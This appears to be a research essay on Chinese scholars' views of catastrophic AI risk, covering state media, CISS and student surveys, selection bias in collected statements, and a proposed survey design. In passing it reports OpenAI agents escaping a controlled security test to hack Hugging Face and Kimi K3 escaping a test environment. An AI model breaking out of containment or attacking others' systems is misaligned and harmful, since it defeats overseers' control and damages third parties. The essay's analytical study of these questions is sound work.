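The two governments had already promised a regular dialogue and an incident channel in September. Even so, Prescott (2026) wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that their September summit might be remembered as "a fatal blunder", because Washington, Beijing and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action. In November, neither leader said which models the guardrails would cover or who would enforce them, so their remarks did not resolve this criticism.

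### Incidents, diplomacy and permission

New evidence explains some of the change. Yao's team became more concerned about present systems and cited the tests that concerned them, as did TC260 in its third framework. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of a controlled security test. A commentary on the *Qiushi* website by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"?* ("Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), compares the agents to a student who escapes from the exam hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong wrote that a growing number of people now saw loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

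The tests that Yao's team cites can't explain how the concern began, because Gao's paper, Zeng's speech and TC260's first loss-of-control scenario all came before them. Governments also responded differently to the evidence. American officials could read the same research in 2025, much of it by American companies, but they gave safety a lower priority.

Diplomatic advantage explains more of the presentation. Zhong moves quickly from the accident to national policy, faulting Europe for strict regulation that holds back innovation and the United States for a market-led approach that pays too little attention to safety and is very likely to send AI off the rails. Zhong cites the Hugging Face incident as proof. One accident at one company is poor evidence about a country's policy, and Kimi K3's escape from its British test environment the following month made the contrast with China harder to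 sustain. Zhong also insists that refusing to develop AI is certainly not the answer. This position lets China take the danger seriously and criticise Washington without giving anything up.

Diplomacy doesn't seem to fully explain the official warnings about AI risk. Sheehan and Singer note that the second framework came out during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. A week later, Chinese diplomats used the UN General Assembly to launch a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. Within ten days of publishing the framework, TC260 was asking organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks, which is more work for Chinese companies than the government would need to create if it only wanted to impress foreigners.

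The explanation that scholars gained wider permission to speak is plausible but the hardest to assess, because they rarely disclose what they decided not to publish. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, and universities keep their research in line with national priorities. Once the Third Plenum, the Politburo and Xi had all addressed AI's risks, it was safer for an editor to publish a warning from Zeng.

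By September 2026, state media had become quite relaxed about covering catastrophic AI risk. In *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, the American translator Cowhig (2026) records that the state news site Guangming Online carried a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Within days, Global Times was attacking Amodei's plan for slowing AI down. Its editors were evidently willing to print an American warning about extinction, but objected to how Amodei proposed to prevent it.

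Party outlets also published people who disagreed with the warnings. In June 2026 the editors of *Red Flag Manuscript* introduced three essays with a note about the ethical risks of AI. In one of them, Yang Jianlei blamed the fear of machines replacing humans on ignorance. In July *Qiushi* itself ran a commentary by Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Always Remain a Human Tool"). Party outlets were allowing debate within limits, and neither side had been made the official position.

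Catastrophic AI risk was never really a forbidden subject. In 2023, Zeng told a Shanghai newspaper why he supported a pause, and in 2024, Andrew Yao spoke of humanity being "eliminated" at a state-backed conference. Permission probably affected how often and how prominently such views appeared more than whether anyone could express them.

An increase in public warnings does not by itself show whether more scholars are worried or whether worried scholars have become more willing to write. Suppose 20 of 100 scholars are seriously worried about extinction, and only one in ten of those 20 is willing to write about it. Readers will see two warnings. If official signals then persuade four in ten of the worried scholars to write, readers will see eight, although nobody has changed their mind. Readers would also see eight if the number of worried scholars had risen to 80 and willingness had stayed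 at one in ten.

On the present record, permission seems to best explain why extinction warnings appeared in Party publications, and new evidence seems to best explain the changes Yao's team made to its account of the risk. Diplomatic advantage explains why so many of the texts end with the failings of the United States or the merits of Chinese initiatives. It does not explain well why Zeng was giving the same warning in 2023, when the United States and Britain were leading the discussion and China had less to gain from joining.

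### How to tell them apart

Accidents involving Chinese models offer the most direct test of whether evidence or diplomatic advantage shapes what Chinese scholars discuss. Researchers could compare what Chinese scholars and newspapers wrote about OpenAI's agents in July 2026 with what they wrote about Kimi K3 in August. Coverage need not be equal, because the OpenAI incident was more serious, with agents attacking another company's servers. But if scholars who treated the first incident as proof that AI can escape control ignored the second, that would suggest diplomatic advantage strongly influenced what they chose to discuss. If they drew the same technical lesson from both, that would suggest the evidence mattered more.

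Material not meant for foreigners would also help show what these scholars believe. Chinese academics advise officials through internal reports, give lectures, and set reading lists for their students. If a scholar warned of extinction in English but advised the government at home to ignore the risk, the public warnings would be diplomacy. Equally alarming advice to Beijing since 2022 would suggest that the scholar had been worried all along and was waiting for a chance to say so publicly. Most of the internal reports will probably stay secret, but old syllabuses and lecture recordings may be available.

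If political permission is the main cause of the increase in warnings, they should become more common soon after a leader's speech, at many universities at once, and should borrow phrases from the speech. If incidents are the main cause, the increase should follow an incident, and scholars should discuss its technical details. July 2026 is a poor test because Xi's speech and the attack on Hugging Face fell so close together. The months after the April 2025 Politburo session would be a better one.

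Mainland scholars could be roughly compared with scholars elsewhere, such as Brian Wong in Hong Kong or Chinese academics at universities in Singapore and Europe, who read the same research but work under different constraints. If warnings rose only on the mainland, that would suggest a change in what scholars there are permitted to say, while a similar rise everywhere would suggest that the research had persuaded people. The groups also differ in funding and in the conferences they attend, so the comparison could only support the other evidence.

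We would learn more about what these scholars believe if official interest cooled than if officials encouraged them further. If Beijing decided that talk of extinction was hurting its AI companies, scholars who kept publishing the same warnings would show that those warnings had never depended on official approval. Silence from the others could mean either caution or a change of mind.

The guardrail talks might similarly test how far diplomatic advantage explains Chinese scholars' warnings about AI risk. If the two governments reach a real agreement, Chinese writers will have less reason to describe American policy as reckless, and Chinese companies may face limits of their own. If scholars then press for strict enforcement against companies in Hangzhou and Beijing as well as San Francisco, that will be better evidence of their fears than any statement they signed while the limits applied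 mainly to other countries' companies.

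## How many Chinese policy scholars hold each view

The share of Chinese policy scholars who are alarmed about catastrophic AI risk, calm about it, or suspicious of the whole subject is unknown, because there appears to be no published survey of them. Researchers have polled security experts, students and the general public, and have collected statements by prominent people, but this work doesn't show how common each view is among policy scholars.

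The indirect evidence supports only rough guesses. Scholars who urgently warn of extinction are probably a minority. Those who want to manage the risk while AI develops, or who call safety a global public good, are probably more common, since both positions fit official language. Scholars who say in print that the danger is invented seem to be rare. These guesses rest on published work, which may reflect only part of what scholars think.

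### Security experts

Tsinghua's CISS publishes a yearly ranking of threats to China, which is the nearest thing to a survey of Chinese international-relations scholars that covers AI. For *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026), the centre used a questionnaire and in-depth interviews with "dozens" of senior experts. It ranked ten risks by probability, severity, controllability and connection with other risks. Tension in the Taiwan Strait came first. AI came eighth, in an entry about AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks, power grids and transport, and loss of control of AI was not among the ten.

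The Chinese edition of CISS (2026) says that AI systems may come close to "recursive self-improvement" within the year. Xue Lan thinks people could lose control of AI at that stage, but the report mentions self-improvement only as a reason to expect more powerful hacking tools.

CISS's *External Security Risks for China in 2025* drew on the views of more than 40 international-relations experts, along with representatives of government agencies and companies. It ranked AI sixth of eight risks. The AI entry covered an arms race, errors in early-warning systems that might start a conflict, disinformation about China, and hackers attacking cross-border payments. Its closest reference to loss of control was a warning that self-learning weapons make it harder to control what triggers an attack. A later list ranked AI eighth, but it has a different length and different categories, so the drop doesn't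 show that the experts became less worried.

CISS does not report how it chose the experts or what share of them gave each answer. It also asked only about external threats to China in a single year. An expert who expected a superintelligence to kill everyone in 2045 would have had no reason to mention it, and an accident in a Chinese laboratory would not be an external threat. Fu Ying, who founded the centre, has signed three IDAIS statements about losing control of AI, so the absence of that risk from the list is poor evidence that the experts dismiss it.

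A proper survey of Chinese policy scholars is possible, even on politically sensitive subjects. *How China Sees the World*, by Feng, He and Li, reports on polling at the annual conference of the Chinese Community of Political Science and International Studies in Beijing from 2014 to 2017. The polling collected more than 1,200 questionnaires about China's power, its relations with the United States and its place in the world, and could track how opinions changed. Conference attendees are not a random sample, and the polling ended five years before ChatGPT was released. Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of these scholars on AI.

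### Students and the public

The best-documented Chinese poll on extreme AI risk surveyed students. Corvino and Li collected 1,028 valid responses for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024) between 18 and 20 April 2024, 510 from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking University. They recruited participants through each university's "Treehole" forum, which only its current students can use, and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan each through WeChat.

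On the question most relevant to diplomacy, 60.7% of students disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 25.7% agreed. Most of the 60.7% probably want the two countries to cooperate, but some may have disagreed because they think AI will be unsafe whatever governments do.

The students' answers about catastrophe depended heavily on what they were asked to compare. Only 17.3% thought AI could pose an extinction-level threat, and 63.7% did not. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. When they ranked AI's risks against each other, surveillance and loss of privacy came first, and existential risk came third overall and second in first-choice votes. The same survey could therefore support a claim that elite students dismiss the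 danger or that they rank it among AI's greatest.

On policy, 35.2% of respondents supported pausing the development of large AI systems worldwide for at least six months, and 43.3% opposed it. Four in five expected AI to do more good than harm, yet 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Scholars such as Yao Xu hold a similar view and want to manage the risk without stopping development.

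These students are not policy scholars, and volunteers from two elite universities don't represent Chinese students in general. Corvino and Li also warn that people in an authoritarian system may give the answers they think the authorities want. The survey was anonymous, but participants had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid. Corvino and Li worry most about the questions on regulation and cooperation with the United States, where the popular answers matched government policy.

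They also cite a Chinese poll by the Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing organisation that Zeng Yi runs. It found that 27.4% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 5.7% supported pausing all research on large models. But 90.8% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. Support for restraining AI evidently varies widely with the kind of restraint proposed.

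The general public seems moderately worried about runaway AI. For CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), 2,000 adults rated 17 threats to China in online polls in July and September 2025. "Uncontrolled" general and super AI ranked 13th, with a score of 2.86 out of 5, and 29.5% of respondents considered the threat high or very high. Nuclear war scored lower, at 2.66, whereas the students had ranked it above AI. The two results are compatible because the students were ranking causes of extinction, not threats to China.

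The list of threats in the survey is a small clue to what some scholars think. In CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024), for which the centre polled 2,662 people that April, the list included the military use of AI and the risks of civilian AI but not uncontrolled AI. By 2025 the centre's researchers evidently thought uncontrolled AI was worth asking about, though that doesn't mean they expect it to happen.

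*The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a Concordia AI report, describes a March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, in which 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two thirds were under 35. It is unclear what the pollsters meant by "loss of control". The Chinese word, *shikong*, can cover an ordinary malfunction, so some of the 63% may have had only that in mind. The report concludes that Chinese polls on AI are of limited quality and that none has a fully representative sample.

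### International surveys

The large international surveys include few or no Chinese policy scholars, so they are not much help here. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on 272 experts on AI risk. Of the 211 whose region the study lists, 17 were from Asia as a whole.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers far more people, but they are AI researchers. Those who took their first degrees in Asia gave a median 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe. On a separate question about the overall effects of human-level AI, the Asian and North American groups both gave a median 5% probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, so the higher extinction estimate may not mean that Asian experts are more frightened. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*,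 critics suggest that the whole survey may have leaned towards alarm.

A survey of this kind exists for American policy experts. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York, asked 350 experts how AI and its governance would affect the world order by 2035. Almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep up. A Chinese think tank could ask Chinese scholars the same questions to find out how widely they share Xue's complaint about slow governance.

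### Collections of statements

Without surveys, foreign readers mostly rely on collections of quotations. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compiled public statements by experts and officials in both countries. For China, they first searched for 通用人工智能, the usual term for artificial general intelligence, then found further search terms in the results, such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐). They prioritized government officials and senior people at leading universities who advise the government.

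Wasil and Durgin concluded that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars had expressed concern about existential risk. They looked for influential people, so the word "influential" partly reflects their method. "Minority" may well be right, but their search could not establish it, because they included only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. This excluded the view that AI would always be a harmless tool, however many scholars held it. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that they did not try to describe the debate over how likely the risks are or to analyse the discussion statistically.

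Their evidence also includes very little about policy scholars. The four Chinese experts they quote by name in the section on China are Zhang Ya-Qin, Fang Binxing, Zeng Yi and the Tsinghua computer scientist Zhang Bo. Only Zeng could reasonably count as a policy scholar.

Concordia AI's collections are broader and more regular, but they show the range of opinions, not how common each one is. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes a "small but influential group" of experts who had agreed with foreign scholars on red lines. Concordia's staff also found warnings in places where foreigners rarely look. In late 2023, for example, Gao Wen wrote about the possible extinction of humanity in newspapers run by the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department. Such articles show that a warning could reach a Party audience, but not how many scholars agreed with Gao.

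The same report shows that counting is possible. Concordia AI set rules for what qualified as a Chinese paper on frontier AI safety, published the dataset, and found an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month over six months, up from six a month before that. A similar dataset for law, public policy and international relations would be much better evidence than quotations. It would help if a second group did the counting too, because Concordia AI advises on AI safety in China and has received consulting fees from companies, which it discloses.

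A long list of contributors can also overstate how many scholars hold a view. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes a World Internet Conference report that Zeng led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report mentions risks to "even human survival" and had about 40 expert contributors. Some of them work outside China, and someone who helped with a passage on data protection may have no settled opinion about extinction. The same caution applies to MIRI's list of alarmed Chinese figures and to the table of signatories to joint statements, which includes only three policy scholars.

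Media coverage is an even weaker guide to scholarly opinion. The AI Frontiers study measured the attention four Western texts received in mainland sources, and two of the texts probably had more than a million Chinese readers each. But only about nine of the 61 sources took a position, too few to measure agreement even among journalists and bloggers. Attention can also have nothing to do with safety. *Situational Awareness* had a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after publication because its author's hedge fund was making money.

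### How a small minority can look like half

Collections of public statements can mislead even if every quotation is accurate and sincere. Suppose China has 200 policy scholars who work on AI, and 20 of them, or 10%, are alarmed about extinction. Alarmed people want to warn others, so 80% of them speak publicly about the subject, while only 10% of the other 180 do. The public then hears from 16 alarmed scholars and 18 others, so 47% of the scholars it hears from are alarmed, almost five times the true share.

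Conference invitations add a second round of selection, which makes the distortion worse. If the organisers of a foreign conference invite eight of the 16 alarmed scholars and two of the 18 others, 80% of the Chinese scholars they invite will be alarmed. A foreign participant might conclude that most Chinese policy scholars fear extinction, although nine in ten do not.

Correcting the figure requires knowing how much more likely alarmed scholars are to speak than the others, and nobody knows the real ratio. In this example they are eight times as likely, so dividing the 16 who spoke by eight gives two alarmed scholars for every 18 others, or one in ten overall. With a different ratio, the same 34 speakers could imply a very different total.

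| Chance that an alarmed scholar speaks publicly, compared with other scholars | True share of alarmed scholars if 16 of 34 public voices are alarmed |
|---|---|
| Eight times as high | 10% |
| Twice as high | 31% |
| The same | 47% |
| Half as high | 64% |
| A quarter as high | 78% |

The last two rows would apply if alarmed scholars had more reason than others to keep quiet. Collecting more quotations would not show which row is right, because 160 alarmed scholars out of 340 would leave the same uncertainty.

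### Politics, invitations and translation

Political limits on what experts can say could make a view look more or less common than it is. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and that a prominent person may sometimes repeat an official message without believing it. Experts have much more freedom where the leadership has not settled on a policy, so their statements there are some indication of what they think.

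Chinese officials now call for AI to remain under human control, so a scholar can safely repeat the warning and may even benefit from doing so. Published work could therefore overstate how many scholars share the official worry. It could also understate how many think Chinese laboratories are reckless, or that Beijing should limit them whatever Washington does, because scholars with those views have good reason to voice them only in private. Support for official Chinese initiatives is probably overstated too, since scholars can praise them without risk.

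Some experts may warn about AI partly to join what the same essay describes as a global class of farsighted technical visionaries. According to the essay, this is more likely when someone has come to the subject recently and has little of substance to say about it. The essay also argues that the warnings are probably not mainly a show for foreigners, because most of the warnings it covers were in Chinese, and many came from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. It deals only with AI scientists, but the argument applies equally well to Xue's interview in the *People's Daily*.

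How a scholar is classified can also depend on which public statement is counted. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In a mid-2025 interview, he said that the right response to a sharp spear is to build a stronger shield, not to blunt the spear. He would be recorded as favouring a pause based on his signature, but might be recorded as opposing one based on the interview.

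Invitations abroad favour scholars who speak English, hold senior posts and already know the organisers. Organisers of AI safety meetings will also invite people already known for worrying about the subject, such as the founders of CnAISDA, which makes Chinese scholars as a whole look more alarmed than they may be. But a law professor at a provincial university with poor English and no travel budget will go unheard abroad whether or not they are worried about AI. Scholars who work on military subjects may find it especially hard to travel or speak freely, whatever their views on AI.

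Translators also influence which articles foreign readers see. A newsletter about AI safety is likely to translate warnings about AI, while one about great-power rivalry may pick articles attacking the US government. *Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so translating it as "safety" can make an article about hackers or political stability seem to be about runaway AI. *The State of AI Safety in China* uses "safety/security" in ambiguous cases, which is clumsy but more accurate.

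Yang Qingfeng notes that philosophers discuss superintelligence as an "existential problem", social scientists as an "ontological risk" and scientists as a "catastrophic risk". A foreign researcher who searched only for the Chinese term for existential risk could therefore miss much of what social scientists have written and underestimate how many scholars are worried.

### A study that would settle the question

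A good study would start with a list of scholars, whether or not they had ever mentioned catastrophe. Researchers could include every author at a mainland institution who had published on AI governance, law, ethics or international relations in a recognised Chinese journal since 2021, including people who write about algorithms in courts or chatbots in schools. They would then draw names at random within each discipline, so that international-relations scholars at Tsinghua did not crowd out lawyers in Wuhan or Chengdu.

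The sample would not need to be large. If 10% of scholars were alarmed, a survey of 50 randomly chosen scholars who answered honestly would usually give an estimate between 2% and 18%. That is imprecise but enough to rule out the 47% in the invented example, whereas conference speeches could not rule it out, however many were collected.

The questionnaire should let people agree with several positions, since many scholars do. Respondents could rate a statement of each position from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answer "don't know".

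| Position | Possible statement |
|---|---|
| Loss of control threatens human survival | There is at least a one-in-ten chance that people will lose control of AI this century and die out as a result. |
| Catastrophe is a risk to manage | Governments can keep the risk of an AI catastrophe acceptably low without slowing AI development. |
| The warnings serve American power | American companies and officials exaggerate existential risk because they benefit from it. |
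| AI remains a tool | An AI system cannot seriously harm people unless someone misuses it or makes an ordinary mistake. |
| Safety is a global public good | China should share its best AI safety methods even with its rivals. |

The researchers should describe loss of control in a sentence or two instead of using the ambiguous word *shikong*. They could also ask half the respondents to rate AI on its own and the other half to rank it beside nuclear war and pandemics. The student survey suggests the two halves might give quite different impressions.

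A few questions should test what respondents already know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Chinese scholars seem to be divided in a similar way, and these questions could help show whether those who call AI a tool have considered this argument and rejected it or have never come across it.

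Anonymity would matter most for questions about China's own conduct, such as whether Beijing should limit Chinese developers even if Washington does nothing. With one method, even the researchers can't tell whether any single "yes" is sincere. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose 240 of 400 people say yes. About 200 of them tossed heads, so about 40 of the 200 who tossed tails answered yes truthfully, which is 20%. The margin of error is larger, about ten percentage points either way instead of four, so researchers should save the method for the most sensitive questions.

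Scholars who don't reply are a more serious problem. If researchers write to 1,000 authors and 400 answer, of whom 40 are alarmed, the obvious estimate is 10%. But the true figure could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the other 600 is alarmed, to 64%, if all of them are. Neither extreme is likely, but scholars who care about the subject are probably more willing to answer a survey about it.

The journals would also help check the survey's results, because everyone on the list has published something. Two readers who didn't know the authors' names could independently classify each article by the positions it supports, with a separate category for articles that don't discuss catastrophe, which may well be the largest. They would work from the Chinese text and separate the views an author holds from those the author only reports. If the scholars who replied had published a similar mix of articles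 to those who didn't, the survey's results would be easier to trust.

The researchers could also compare the articles with the same scholars' anonymous answers. If 5% of the scholars had warned of extinction in print but 25% said anonymously that they feared it, the articles would understate the scholars' concern. If the percentages were reversed, some of the published warnings would reflect diplomacy more than sincere belief. To protect the scholars' anonymity, the researchers should compare only totals for large groups and never link an answer to a name.

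A Chinese university would probably have to run the survey, since scholars may hesitate to answer political questions from a foreign institution. Foreign researchers could help write the questions and check how the articles are classified. Repeating the survey every year, as Feng, He and Li did with theirs, would show whether opinions change after an accident, a leader's speech or a new American policy.
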